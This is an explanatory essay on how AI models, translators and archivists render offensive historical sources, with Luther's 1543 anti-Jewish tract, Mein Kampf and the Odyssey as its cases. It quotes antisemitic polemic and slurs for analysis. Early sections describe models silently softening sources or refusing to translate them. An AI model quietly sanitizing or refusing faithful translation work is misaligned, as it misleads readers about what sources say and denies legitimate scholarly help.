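# Faithfulness and sanitization when AI translates or summarizes offensive historical sources

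## What choices does a model face when a historical source is offensive?

Historians, students and amateur genealogists now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to translate, transcribe and summarize old documents. Many old documents are offensive because they contain slurs, attacks on other religions and peoples, or assumptions about human worth that most readers today reject. Translators and editors have long argued about how to handle this material. A model has to handle it too, and its output often includes no note explaining how it did so.

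A *rendering* is any version of a source that a person or a model produces. A rendering is *faithful* when it lets the reader judge correctly what the source says, how harshly, and with what attitude. *Sanitization* is any change that makes the source look less offensive than it is. It can mean *softening* a passage (replacing its offensive wording with something milder), leaving the passage out, or summarizing it so loosely that the offence disappears.

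### One sentence, six ways

*Von den Juden und ihren Lügen* ("On the Jews and Their Lies") is a 1543 tract by Martin Luther, the German theologian who set off the Protestant Reformation. Luther writes, "Ein solch verzweivelt, durchboeset, durchgifftet, durchteufelt ding ists umb diese Jueden". Martin Bertram, who translated the tract for *Luther's Works* (1971), has "Such a desperate, thoroughly evil poisonous and devilish lot are these Jews". The sentence continues, "so diese 1400. jar unser plage, pestilentz und alles unglueck gewest und noch sind". Luther is claiming that for fourteen centuries the Jews, in Bertram's English, "have been and still are our plague, our pestilence, and our misfortune".

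Just before this sentence, Luther accuses Jews of living on wealth stolen from Christians, and just after it he tells pastors to press their rulers to put Jews to forced labor. Here are six ways a translator or model could handle the sentence, with wordings invented for illustration.

| Treatment | What the reader gets | What the reader may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| In full | "These Jews are a thing so desperate, so steeped in evil, in poison, in the devil, and for 1,400 years they have been our plague, pestilence and every misfortune, and still are." | That Luther wrote this way about Jews all his life, and that his allies agreed |
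| In full, with a note | The same sentence, plus: "Luther wrote far more kindly of Jews in 1523, and many of his colleagues rejected this tract." | Not much, though some will take the context for an excuse |
| Softened | "These Jews are a troublesome people who have caused us hardship for 1,400 years." | That Luther had a grievance and put it with restraint |
| Omitted with a mark | "[One sentence about the Jews omitted.]" | Whatever they care to imagine, milder or worse |
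| Omitted silently | The charge of theft, then straight on to the advice for pastors | That there was never anything in between |
| Vague summary | "Luther criticizes Jewish beliefs and gives advice to pastors." | That this was a dispute about doctrine |

A complete translation can mislead if it stands alone. Hans Hillerbrand provides the missing context in his *Introduction to Volume 5* of The Annotated Luther, a recent English edition that includes the tract. He explains that readers welcomed Luther's 1523 treatise for its sympathetic tone, but that twenty years later Luther treated Jews with the scorn he had once condemned. Hillerbrand adds that Luther was largely repeating anti-Jewish commonplaces, which he considers mitigating but not an excuse. A note that mentioned only the commonplaces would bias the reader in Luther's favour, so the choice of what to include in a note also matters.

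The softened version looks like evidence, so a student can quote it in an essay. It also removes details that seemed to be mere abuse. In November 1879 the historian Heinrich von Treitschke wrote "Die Juden sind unser Unglück", "the Jews are our misfortune", in a text that German History in Documents and Images presents under that phrase. Treitschke may or may not have had Luther in mind, but a reader who sees only "hardship" in place of Luther's "unglueck" has no reason to ask.

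The two omissions differ in what the reader can find out. A change is *marked* if the editor or model tells the reader about it, and *silent* if not. The website of the Protestant Theological University in the Netherlands has an extract of Luther's German that marks its cuts well. The heading lists the pages included and bracketed dots show where text is missing, so a reader who wants the rest knows where to look.

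Silent cuts, once discovered, also make accusations of suppression harder to answer. In 1948 an American antisemitic group, the Christian Nationalist Crusade, published parts of Luther's tract in English and alleged a "well organized plot to keep this book hidden". Holmio, in *Martin Luther Friend or Foe of the Jews*, could easily reply that every edition of Luther's complete works includes it. That reply would not have been possible if the editors had quietly dropped the tract.

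Editors can also mark their changes more or less fully. Fortress Press says in its *Series Introduction* to The Annotated Luther that its editors revised every piece to follow modern principles of inclusive language. Some of these revisions are a matter of accuracy, since Luther's word *Mensch* means a human being and "man" would add an ambiguity that the German lacks. The editors also admit to "editorial liberties", and they often, but not always, explain their larger departures from the older translation. Readers therefore know that the editors may have changed the wording on any given page, but they may not know where.

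A sentence missing from a translation was not necessarily cut by the translator. One early printing of Luther's text, recorded as B in the scholarly Weimar edition, adds a line directly after the example sentence, saying that in the Jews, Christians have "rechte Teufel" (real devils). Bertram's English translation does not have this line and goes straight on to the pastors. Someone checking it against printing B would conclude that he had left the line out to soften the text, but his translation matches the edition's main text, which does not have the line either.

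A model has one more option, which is to refuse. Refusal misinforms nobody about Luther. It just leaves the reader without a text.

### Slurs, polemic and period attitudes

The example sentence is offensive because it is *polemic*, writing meant to attack a person, a group or a belief. A search for forbidden words would find nothing in it, since "Jueden" is simply Luther's word for Jews, and "plague" and "devilish" are ordinary words. Polemic differs from a *slur*, a word that insults a group in the act of naming it, and from a *period attitude*, a moral or social view common when the author wrote, which may be expressed without any offensive word. Luther's tract has all three, and a model that preserves one of them perfectly can still lose another.

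When Luther proposes tearing down Jewish houses, he writes that the owners can live under a roof or in a barn, like the Roma, whom he calls by an old German name that many Roma now regard as a slur. Bertram's translation uses the equally old English name. A model that writes "Roma" removes the slur but leaves the polemic intact, because Luther's point is that living in a barn should teach the Jews that they are not masters in the country. A model that keeps the old name in quotation marks but summarizes the rest as "remarks on housing" removes the polemic instead.

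Period attitudes are easier to lose because the wording doesn't draw attention to them. A few lines after the example sentence, Luther calls the Jews "our guests" and the Christians their hosts. The words sound friendly, but they assume that Jewish families who had lived in German lands for centuries were visitors. His demand for their expulsion, which follows within a page, depends on that assumption. Suppose a model translates every insult in the passage at full strength, including Bertram's "lazy weaklings and indolent bellies", but has Luther complain about his Jewish "neighbours". The translation keeps the abuse but loses the idea that Jews did not belong in Germany, and it gives Luther a modern notion of who belongs to a country. This is a small case of *modernizing attitudes*, which means giving a historical author present-day moral views.

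Luther wants the authorities to confiscate all the Jews' cash, silver and gold, on the ground that they got it by usury. He then wants them to pay a hundred florins or more to any Jew who sincerely converts, so that he can set himself up in some occupation and support his "poor wife and children". The tone is almost kindly. Each phrase of the summary "Luther proposed financial help for Jewish families" could be defended, but the summary is grossly misleading because it omits the confiscation and the condition of conversion.

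Hillerbrand finds Luther's crude wording and his cruel proposals about equally astonishing. Luther's advice to set fire to synagogues, or to forbid rabbis to teach on pain of death, is cruel but not crude, so a model that filters only for crude language will keep it unchanged while softening the adjectives. That may be the most misleading rendering of all, because it makes Luther sound calm while keeping his seven-point programme.

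### How much room each task leaves

Whether a change counts as sanitization depends on what the reader asked for.

*Transcription*, copying the words of a page or an image into typed text, leaves the least room for choice. The transcriber decides how to write old umlauts, what to do with abbreviations and how to show an illegible word, but has to keep Luther's insults as written. Replacing a word with a milder one is an error, and anyone who can read the page can show it.

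A translator has some choice at every word. Luther builds three of his four adjectives with *durch-* ("through"), calling the Jews evil, poisoned and bedevilled through and through. English has no such pattern, and Bertram's translation uses "thoroughly" only once. This loses some of the force, though few people would accuse Bertram of protecting Luther. But a translator who did want to protect him could pick the mildest defensible word each time, and the whole translation would then falsify the source even though no single choice looked like a falsification.

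A *paraphrase* restates a passage in other words, but it must still convey the content and the intensity of the tone. "Luther calls the Jews thoroughly wicked and blames them for every disaster of the last 1,400 years" is a fair paraphrase of the example. The softened version in the table is not, even though it follows the original sentence more closely.

In a summary, the writer also decides what to mention. The tract fills about 135 pages in the Weimar edition, so a one-paragraph summary must omit nearly everything. It can reasonably leave out the example sentence, but leaving out the call to burn synagogues would be a mistake. A short summary can still be specific. In a declaration to the Jewish community, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA) acknowledges Luther's "anti-Judaic diatribes" and the "violent recommendations" of his later writings. Those four words repeat none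 of his insults, yet they give a reader who knows nothing else about the tract a roughly correct idea of it. "Criticizes Jewish beliefs" is just as short but would give the same reader a false idea of the tract.

Sanitizing is hardest to catch in a summary, because a reader has to know the whole book to check it, whereas they can check a transcription by looking at the page.

### Whose words are they?

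Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, which helps in judging whether a model should hesitate over insults that are Luther's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), a speaker who says "Jim went to Paris" *uses* the word "Jim" to talk about a man, while one who says "'Jim' has three letters" *mentions* it to talk about the word itself. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply the distinction to hateful language. Someone who writes that Jews are born greedy is using the stereotype, while someone who writes that the charge of inborn greed comes from medieval stereotypes is mentioning it. They count as mention both words discussed as words and words that a writer attributes to somebody else.

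By that standard, a translator of Luther is mentioning his words throughout, because every sentence has an implied "Luther wrote" in front of it. But a translation normally carries no quotation marks and keeps the first person, so the "our" in "our plague" stays "our". If someone quotes that sentence from a chatbot's answer without the request that led to it, it looks exactly like abuse from the chatbot.

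The philosophy of quotation also shows what is wrong with softening. A quotation is a claim about somebody's words, so replacing a word, even with a synonym, can make the claim false. For example, "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor." "Luther called the Jews 'troublesome'" is likewise a false statement about Luther, even if the softening is well meant. A translator has to replace every word but still vouches that the meaning and force are Luther's, which is untrue of a softened translation.

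Calling something a mention does not settle whether it is harmless. According to the encyclopedia, a speaker can use and mention the same words at once, as when someone reports that Quine said quotation "has a certain anomalous feature". In a looser sense, the Christian Nationalist Crusade did both when it printed Luther's words under his name and endorsed them. Philosophers disagree about whether quoting a slur can wrong people even if the person quoting it does not endorse it.

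### Two places where behaviour takes shape

A model's handling of Luther depends mainly on how its developer trained it and on what software stands around it.

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. At that stage it will continue an abusive sermon as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it further on human preferences. In the classic method, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their choices so that it can score answers no person has seen. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. Many developers now have AI judges make some of the comparisons using written principles.

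Training tends to reward polite answers, because people tend to prefer them and developers usually want hateful ones marked down. This suits most requests, but a translation of Luther is scored as an answer too. A careful judge who has read the request will see that the insults are Luther's and reward the translation that keeps them. Whether the model learns this exception depends on how often such cases came up in training and how the judges treated them. If they were rare, the model may apply its general habit of politeness to a text where it does not belong. Researchers have had to measure how often that happens.

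Preference training changes how likely a model is to choose one word over another. A model might come to favour "difficult" slightly over "devilish", or add a disapproving sentence at the end. This softening leaves no record unless the model reasons about the choice in writing, because nobody crosses out one word and replaces it with another.

A *content filter* is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It is separate from the model and can block what goes into the model or what comes out. Microsoft offers models from several developers through its Azure cloud service. According to its documentation from late 2025, the service's filter uses classifiers to check both the user's request and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. The customer who builds an application chooses the level at which blocking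 starts, and needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off.

In its hate category, Microsoft rates terms that appear in a historical or educational context as safe, and slurs in a research paper, a dictionary or a direct quotation in the media as low. It rates dehumanizing a group as medium, and propaganda that calls for violence against a group as high. Luther's tract belongs at high if read literally, but at safe or low if read as a quoted historical document. A translation presented without context gives a classifier little evidence of which reading applies. In the violence category, Microsoft rates even historical references to the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification" as medium, so an application that blocks content rated medium or higher could block a neutral account. Microsoft trained and tested these text classifiers on eight modern languages, including German, and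 warns that quality may vary in others. This warning applies to Latin, in which much European religious polemic survives.

Such a filter can block either the German the user pastes in or the English the model writes. If it blocks the request, the application receives an error message. If it blocks the answer, the application usually receives a code that identifies the filter as the reason, but no text. When an application displays text as the model produces it, the translation stops partway, with the same code. If the filter itself breaks down, the request goes through unfiltered, so a passage that fails one day may succeed on another.

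A filter can therefore cut a passage but cannot tone it down. It flags the cut to the application, and Microsoft lets the application's developer decide what to do with that flag. If the developer passes it on, the reader knows that something is missing. Otherwise, Luther's tract may seem to end in the middle of a page.

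## What have translators argued about keeping or softening offensive text?

Unlike a content filter, which can only cut a passage, a translator can keep every sentence and still change how harsh it sounds. Translators were arguing about how far they may go long before language models existed, but few of them had slurs or hatred in mind. They developed their theories by working on Plato, the Bible and the modern novel, so applying those theories to Luther takes some effort, and they don't cover every case.

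### Moving the reader or moving the writer

Much of the debate goes back to Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian who translated Plato. He lectured on translation at the Royal Academy of Science in Berlin on 24 June 1813 (Pym, 1995, *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*). In *On the Different Methods of Translating*, he argued that a translator has only two options. The translator can leave the writer in place and move the reader, who then keeps noticing that a foreigner is speaking, or bring the writer to the reader, so that a Roman author talks as he would have if he had been born German.

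Schleiermacher thought that bringing the writer to the reader was an empty aim. He argued that people think in their own language, so nobody can say what Tacitus would have written as a German, and that removing everything Latin gave him would remove his thoughts too. Similarly, nobody can say what Luther would have written about Jews as a pastor in Ohio today. He might have belonged to the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, which has publicly rejected Luther's anti-Jewish writings, or he might have run a neo-Nazi website. A translator who pretends to know can give Luther any attitude, including a modern one.

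Schleiermacher also saw that such a translator would have to cut or replace parts of a comedy, because comedy depends on the manners of its time. A Greek playwright who has to sound like a native Berliner cannot say some things. Alexander Pope made this kind of replacement in 1726. Homer compares the sleepless Odysseus to a man turning a sausage over a fire, but according to Burrow in *Light through the Fog*, Pope could not bring himself to mention the sausage and wrote "sav'ry cates" instead. Schleiermacher says a translator who moves the reader toward the author has "no incentive at all" to make such changes, because the reader knows that the author lived in another world.

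He admits that this requires the translator to write stiff, odd German and risk looking incompetent. The risk is greater with a hateful text, because readers may blame the translator for abuse left unsoftened.

Lawrence Venuti, an American translator and theorist, popularized the most common names for the two approaches. *Domestication* makes a text read as if it were written for today's reader, while *foreignization* keeps its distance from that reader visible. In *Genealogies of Translation Theory* (1991), and later in *The Translator's Invisibility*, Venuti complains that publishers, reviewers and readers call a translation good when it reads so fluently that it does not seem to be a translation, and they forget that somebody chose the words. This matters for offensive sources because "a troublesome people who have caused us hardship" is smooth English, so a reader has no reason to suspect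 a change. Most readers of a translation also have nothing to compare it with, whereas readers of an old novel edited in its own language can compare it with earlier copies.

But a fluent translation isn't necessarily milder, since the translator may equally well add an insult where modern English would have one. Venuti's argument is also partly moral, in that he thinks English-speaking readers owe respect to foreign cultures whose differences their publishers smooth away. This applies better to a novelist from a small country than to Luther, a powerful man attacking a minority in his own country. A foreignizing translator would keep Luther's claim that the Jews are "guests", and might try to imitate his string of *durch-* adjectives, but would still have to decide which English insult matches a German one.

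### The same words or the same effect

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who advised Bible translators, instead described the choice as one between *formal equivalence* and *dynamic equivalence* in *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964). Formal equivalence means keeping as close as possible to the form and content of the original, while dynamic equivalence means translating so that readers today respond much as the first readers responded to the source. Nida's well-known example of dynamic equivalence is J. B. Phillips's translation of Paul, which tells the congregation to shake hands heartily rather than greet one another with a holy kiss.

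Dynamic equivalence seems to require that a translated slur offend as strongly as the original did. But the phrase "first readers" in Nida's formula is ambiguous, since a Saxon pastor who opened Luther's tract in 1543 and a Jew who heard about it that year did not respond alike. Reproducing the tract's effect on pastors who agreed with it would mean stirring up contempt for Jews, which no reputable translator wants. A translation that frightens or disgusts readers instead reproduces the reaction of the people Luther attacked. The formula doesn't specify which response to reproduce. Formal equivalence avoids this problem, but a literal translation of a slur can be less offensive than the original.

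Nida and Charles Taber set a more useful limit in *The Theory and Practice of Translation* (1969). A translator may spell out what the original wording implies, but may not change the content to suit the readers' culture or add information the wording does not imply. Under this rule, a translator of Luther may neither soften his insults nor add new ones.

### Purpose, loyalty and patrons

In 1984 the German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer argued that a translation's purpose should determine how closely it follows the source. Their approach is called *skopos* theory, after the Greek word for "aim." A historian studying Luther's language needs every insult, while a museum writing a panel for ten-year-olds may need one plain sentence saying that he urged rulers to burn synagogues. Someone who pastes a page into a chatbot and types "translate this" has stated no purpose, so the model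 has to infer one. If it softens the text for a general reader, a historian won't get the wording they need.

Purpose alone can justify nearly anything, though. The cuts that the Nazi government demanded to the English *Mein Kampf* in 1933 served a clear purpose. Christiane Nord, who works in the same tradition as Reiss and Vermeer, added a requirement she calls *loyalty*. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (1997), she distinguishes fidelity, which is a relation between two texts, from loyalty, which a translator owes to the author, the readers and whoever commissioned the work. If readers expect a translation to show the author's attitude, a translator who alters that attitude has to tell them.

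Nord's answer to silent changes is firm, but her position on hateful authors is weaker. She wants a translation's purpose to be compatible with the author's intentions, and Luther intended rulers to burn synagogues. Read strictly, her rule makes any edition meant to refute him disloyal. Her distinction between two kinds of translation partly solves this problem. An *instrumental* translation serves the original's purpose for new readers, while a *documentary* one shows them what somebody once said to somebody else. A documentary translation of Luther reports the incitement without addressing it to anyone. Even so, Nord's list of people to whom translators owe loyalty leaves out those a polemic attacks, who did not write it or commission the translation and may not be its intended readers.

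In *Translation, Rewriting, and the Manipulation of Literary Fame* (1992), the Belgian scholar André Lefevere treats translation as rewriting that translators adapt to the ideology of their time and the wishes of their patrons, the people and institutions that pay for or publish the work. One of his cases is Anneliese Schütz's translation of Anne Frank's diary for the 1950 German edition. The diary's joking house rules for the people in hiding permit all civilized languages, and therefore no German. Schütz's version permits all civilized languages, provided that people speak quietly. Frank also wrote that no enmity in the world was greater than that between Germans and Jews, and Schütz changed "Germans" to "these Germans". She explained that a book meant to sell in Germany should not insult Germans.

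Lefevere does not say what Schütz should have done, so his work offers little help to a translator deciding how to translate a slur. It is more useful to readers who suspect that a translation has been altered, because they can start by checking the passages that would have offended the buyer or the patron. A company that trains a language model is a patron in Lefevere's terms.

### The problem of equal force

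All these positions require a translator to know how strong the original was, which is often the hardest part. An old insult should have *equal force* in translation, meaning the strength it had for the people who first used and heard it. Schleiermacher noticed this difficulty even within one language, where the same words can be stronger or weaker when we say them than when someone else does.

In 1520, for example, being called a heretic could lead to being burned at the stake, whereas people now casually call themselves heretics. A translator who writes "heretic" for Luther's *Ketzer* has the right word but loses most of its threat. "Devilish", in Bertram's translation of the tract, has weakened in the same way. Luther believed in the devil and used the word seriously, but some of Bertram's readers will take it to mean something closer to "mischievous".

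Other words have become more offensive over time. Luther's *Weib* was the ordinary German word for a woman or wife, but in modern German it is usually contemptuous. "Colored" was a polite word in 1909, when the founders of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People began their work. A translator who replaces such a word with a modern insult adds contempt that the original word did not carry, though the author may have felt contempt and shown it elsewhere.

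Some insults have no counterpart in the target language, and Schleiermacher's lecture contains one. Explaining why a writer would hate to produce foreign-sounding German, he asks who would not rather father children who show the paternal stock pure than *Blendlinge*, a word for offspring of mixed breed. Pym used the word in the title of his essay. Waltraud Bartscht translates this as "children who are in their parent's image rather than bastards". "Bastards" is ruder than the German, but it insults people for having unmarried parents, while *Blendlinge* insults them for mixed descent. Bartscht's version is therefore harsher but loses a period attitude about purity of blood.

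A translator can find evidence of how offensive a word was in its time by checking how the same author uses it elsewhere, whether anyone went to court over it, and how contemporaries reacted. In 1545 the pastors of Zurich complained in print that another of Luther's anti-Jewish books would have been hard to excuse even from a swineherd, so it is a mistake to assume that everybody wrote like that in the sixteenth century. Where no such evidence survives, the honest course is to choose a word and explain in a note what the original literally means and how uncertain the match is.

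### Martial in Italian

The Roman poet Martial wrote many obscene epigrams in the first century AD. Walter Ker translated him for the Loeb Classical Library, which prints the Greek or Latin opposite a translation. In the first volume of Martial's *Epigrams* (1919), poems that Ker thought impossible in English appear in Italian. One tells a man named Papylus that he could sniff his own erection.

Anyone who knew Latin could read the original on the facing page. The Italian was also easy to spot among the English, so a curious schoolboy could find the most offensive poems by flicking through. Ker in effect kept these poems from readers who knew only English, while those who knew Latin or Italian, most of them expensively educated, could still understand them.

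The Italian is milder than the Latin. It keeps Martial's word *mentula*, which was the coarse everyday word for a penis in Latin but is a bookish borrowing in Italian. It also loses the comparison, since Martial says that the penis is as big as the nose and the Italian just makes both huge. The translator was probably Giuspanio Graglia of Turin, who published a complete Italian Martial, *Tutti gli epigrammi di M. Val. Marziale*, in London from 1782, promising on the title page that he had translated it faithfully.

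Reiss and Vermeer's theory gives Ker a defence, because his purpose was to help people read the Latin without causing the publisher an obscenity scandal. Harvard University Press was still reprinting the second volume of Martial's *Epigrams* (1920) in 1950. According to the Born Eunuchs Library, a personal website, other translators left such poems in Latin, and D. R. Shackleton Bailey translated every epigram into English in a new Loeb edition of 1993.

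### *Mein Kampf*, cut, condensed and clumsy

Edgar Dugdale, a British translator, cut *Mein Kampf* from 780 pages to 297 before he had a publisher. *Mein Kampf in America* (Lankiewicz, 2016) quotes his explanation that he took care to keep every point Hitler made and shortened the book only to get it published. He and his wife were active in the Zionist movement, so he was hardly protecting Hitler. But after *The Times* of London ran extracts in July 1933, the Nazi government insisted on vetting the translation and demanded further cuts. The publishers then dropped Hitler's claim that Jews were behind all prostitution, his praise of Japan as the one nation immune to Jewish propaganda, and his stated belief in the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot to rule the world.

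Houghton Mifflin published the result in America that October as *My Battle*. President Roosevelt, who had read the German, wrote in his copy that it was "so expurgated as to give a wholly false view of what Hitler is". The translation kept some of Hitler's antisemitism, and James Gerard, a former American ambassador to Berlin, called it a "hymn of hate" against the Jews in his review for *The New York Times*. Some later accounts overstate the cuts. Futility Closet's *The Full Story* (2017), for instance, relates that the journalist Alan Cranston, later a US senator, worried that the English version omitted Hitler's antisemitism. The cuts removed the wildest parts of the conspiracy theory, which made it easier to suppose that Hitler merely shared a common prejudice. The critic H. L. Mencken called the antisemitism "nothing to marvel over" that December, though he read German, so the cuts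 may not have influenced his view.

Cranston's reply, in 1939, was a 32-page tabloid that he dictated from the German in about eight days. Its title, as recorded by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes it as a "New Unexpurgated Translation Condensed with Critical Comments and Explanatory Notes". Futility Closet puts the tabloid at 70,000 words, about a quarter of Hitler's 270,000. A newspaper report of January 1939, *Royalties for Jews*, puts the existing English editions at a third of the original. Cranston thus seems to have kept less of the book than Dugdale did, even though his title called the translation unexpurgated.

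Cranston chose different parts. The bookseller Ptak describes his tabloid as a selection of "choice bits", including heinous passages missing from other English versions. It left out hundreds of tedious pages, so its readers met a more concentrated Hitler than readers of the German did. Cranston marked the condensing in his title, argued with Hitler in his notes, and wanted to warn Americans, so Nord could hardly accuse him of disloyalty to his readers. His selection still shows that a translator can, without adding a word, make a source look more relentlessly offensive than it is. The Capitol Dome reports that Houghton Mifflin sued for copyright infringement and that a federal judge halted publication on 14 July 1939. An unabridged edition licensed by Houghton Mifflin had come out at almost the same time as Cranston's.

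In France the dispute has been about style. In Raw Story's *French publisher releases new Mein Kampf edition to confront Nazism*, the historian Hélène Miard-Delacroix says that the first French translator, in 1934, kept the racism and antisemitism but tried to improve the writing, "because Hitler had no literary ability". In 1938 the publisher Fayard issued another version without Hitler's attacks on the French. Schütz later took similar care not to offend German buyers.

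What the 1934 translator did is an example of what Antoine Berman, a French translator and critic, called *ennoblement*, making a translation more elegant than its original. In a 1985 essay, Berman listed it among twelve tendencies by which translators deform prose, often without noticing. They also tidy the syntax, explain what the author left obscure, lengthen sentences, and lose patterns of repeated words. Berman was defending great novels, whose roughness he valued, but his list also applies to a bad book. An elegant *Mein Kampf* keeps every hateful claim and makes its author sound like a capable thinker. Berman would presumably advise leaving a slur as ugly as it is, but his list does not cover what a translator owes to a reader whom the slur hurts.

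The French critical edition of 2021, *Historiciser le mal* ("Historicizing Evil"), took the opposite approach. The team judged translator Olivier Mannoni's first version too literary, according to Droits & Libertés' *La barbarie déconstruite* (2021). He then redid it to restore the original's defects, which TransLittérature (2021) lists: confusions, syllogisms, misplaced conjunctions, an excess of adverbs, archaisms and incoherent sentences. The historians on the team wrote an introduction to each of the 27 chapters and, by Fayard's count, adapted 3,000 notes from the German critical edition.

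Florent Brayard, who led the team, says in CNRS Le Journal's *Mein Kampf reste une source irremplaçable pour la compréhension du nazisme* that the first task was to make the translation as exact as possible. Modern Ghana's *New French version of Mein Kampf renders turgidity* also quotes a wish to "desanctify this heavy, slow, boring book, which won't convince anyone". These aims are compatible only if the German is that bad. A translator who wanted to bore readers could make the French worse than the original. Mannoni started with the opposite fault, making the French better than the original, so the danger was probably small. Bad prose can also be harmful. Droits & Libertés cites a description of Hitler's language as hypnotic because it is confused. If that is right, a translator who keeps the confusion also keeps some of the language's power.

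### The insults in the *Odyssey*

Near the end of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus kills the suitors who have been pursuing his wife Penelope, and his son Telemachus hangs the enslaved women who slept with them. In Robert Fagles's 1996 translation, Telemachus calls these women sluts and whores. Emily Wilson, who published her own translation in 2017, wrote in an essay for Time that nothing in the Greek here corresponds to those words. Wilson (2017) explains in *A Translator's Reckoning With the Women of the Odyssey* that Telemachus uses only a feminine form meaning roughly "those women who". The Victorian translation by Butcher and Lang, which is still in circulation, doesn't use the insults either. In their version, Telemachus speaks of "these women" who "have lain with the wooers".

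There is a case for Fagles's insult. Telemachus is refusing the women a clean death, and an actor would deliver the speech with contempt. By Nida's test of effect, an insult might convey that hatred. But Nida and Taber's limit excludes it because it adds information that the original wording does not imply. It also gives the killing a modern moral excuse. Wilson argues that translators have projected their own bias onto antiquity, though she said in a lecture reported in Harvard Gazette's *New chapter for 'The Odyssey'* (2018) that she does not think they did it on purpose.

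Elsewhere the Greek does contain an insult. *Unveiling The Odyssey* (Masalin, 2024) compares three English translations, and the comparison is more revealing alongside a literal version of the Greek.

| Speaker and target | Greek, literally | Fitzgerald (1961) | Fagles (1996) | Wilson (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odysseus to Melantho, one of the women (Book 18) | "dog" | "you slut" | "you bitch" | "You little dog!" |
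| Penelope to Melantho (Book 19) | "bold, fearless dog" | "shameless, through and through" | "you brazen, shameless bitch" | "You brazen, shameless dog!" |
| The nurse Eurycleia, of the women (Book 19) | "these dogs" | "these strumpets" | "all these bitches" | "these bad girls", who "are hounding you" |
| Telemachus, of the women he hangs (Book 22) | "those who" | "trulls", "you sluts" | "You sluts — the suitors' whores!" | "these girls" |

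Homer's word *kyon* can mean a dog of either sex, and as an insult it accuses someone of shamelessness. Odysseus also shouts the plural at the suitors, which Fagles translates as "You dogs!" His "bitch" therefore turns an insult that Homer's characters use against both men and women into one for women only. But "little dog" sounds harmless and lacks the venom of "bitch". English has no word with both the meaning and the force. Fitzgerald errs in both directions, dropping the dog from Penelope's speech and giving Telemachus two insults that are not in Homer.

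Wilson also softens some insults. Eurycleia calls the women dogs, but Wilson calls them "bad girls" and moves the dog metaphor into the verb. She does much the same when Helen, whose elopement led to the Trojan War, calls herself dog-faced. A reader on the classics forum Textkit, in the thread *Wilson's Odyssey*, quotes Wilson's explanation that "hounded" keeps the metaphor and that her Helen, like Homer's, does not blame herself. The reader was not satisfied, with some reason, since Wilson's English turns Helen's description of herself into something that happens to the Greeks.

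Berman's list can be used to defend Wilson, because it includes the loss of a network of repeated words. Wilson repeats the dog imagery throughout the poem. When Odysseus steadies his heart by recalling a worse day, Homer uses an adjective that literally means "more doglike", and Wilson writes "hounded by worse". Fitzgerald's "slut", "shameless" and "strumpets" don't mention dogs, so they lose the connection between these passages.

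Wilson can also make a character look worse than Homer does. When the shipwrecked Odysseus stands naked before some young women, he uses a stock epithet about their hair, which Wilson turns into a direct compliment to "pretty girls". Burrow thinks this makes him sound like "a bit of a creep". Her phrase "these girls" in Book 22 is not an insult, but it is not neutral either. The Greek does not give the women's age, and Wilson says she wanted the scene to have pathos.

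Readers of older versions are least likely to notice the softening of one period attitude, the acceptance of slavery. Fagles has "chambermaid" and "handmaids" where Wilson has "slave" and "slaves". The editor of Samuel Butler's translation for Light and Matter found so many euphemisms about slavery, sex and religion that the editor changed some of Butler's servants back to slaves. But "slave" can also be wrong. In another Textkit thread, *Translation or translation?*, a contributor objects that Wilson has turned a "venerable housekeeper" into "a humble slave girl". Wilson later said in an August 2026 interview, WHYY's *A Penn professor's 'Odyssey' became a cultural flashpoint*, that she had overused "slave" where Greek has different terms for different categories of enslaved people, and that she was about halfway through retranslating the whole poem.

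## How do archivists and editors present offensive sources?

Archivists have an easier task than translators because they can usually leave the author's words unchanged. They add their own descriptions of the material: a title in the catalogue, a summary of the collection, and a *finding aid*, which lists what each box holds. The Rhode Island State Archives explains in its *State Archives’ Statement on Potentially Harmful Content* that its staff cannot alter original records but can revise harmful language in earlier staff's descriptions of them.

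The line between the source's words and the cataloguer's is harder to draw in catalogue titles, because many were copied from what the file's creator wrote on the folder. The National Archives' *Our approach to offensive terminology* explains how the British government's archive handles this across 24 million descriptions. Offensive words from the record can stay, in quotation marks, to show that somebody else chose them. Staff replace offensive words that cataloguers chose themselves with neutral ones. This applies the distinction between using a word and mentioning it, so the same slur can stay in one entry and be replaced in another.

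The archive keeps the record's original terms partly because they are evidence of how officials thought. The terms also help researchers, including those who want to challenge those officials, find relevant records.

### Reparative description

Archivists call the repair of their own descriptions *reparative description*, which the Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines as remedying practices or data that exclude, silence, harm or mischaracterize marginalized people. Mischaracterizing includes mistakes as well as insults, and some revised entries are both more accurate and more polite than the old ones.

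*Writing titles for descriptions of Indigenous-related archival materials* describes a procedure that Library and Archives Canada has had since January 2019. Archivists keep acceptable titles and write new ones where none exist. If the original title is offensive, they write a new one in square brackets and put the original immediately after it.

The original title of one government file about a forest reserve in Alberta includes "Trespass by and Removal of Evan Moberly and Family and other Half-Breeds". The new title, in brackets, has "Attempted Removal of Evan Moberly and Family and other Métis Families". After it come the words "Original title" and the full original title.

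The archivist has replaced an insulting name but has also dropped "Trespass", which is not offensive. The word reflects the government's view that these families had no right to be there, much as Luther's "guests" reflects his view of the Jews. Keeping it in the new title would endorse the government's view, and dropping it without notice would hide that view from readers. The entry avoids both problems only because it still shows the old title. The new title also adds "Attempted", a claim about what happened, presumably based on the file.

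Other entries work the same way. The original title of a 1939 photograph calls its subject, Pitula, "a supposedly beautiful Eskimo girl", and the new one describes her as an Inuit girl sitting on blankets indoors. The sneer in "supposedly" remains only in the second half of the entry. The title of a trader's French word list mentioned only the language of "sauvages", so nobody searching for Cree would have found it until an archivist named the language. "Slave Dance at Fort Providence" became "Dene Dance" because "Slave", an outsiders' name for a Dene people, could be misread as the dancers' legal status.

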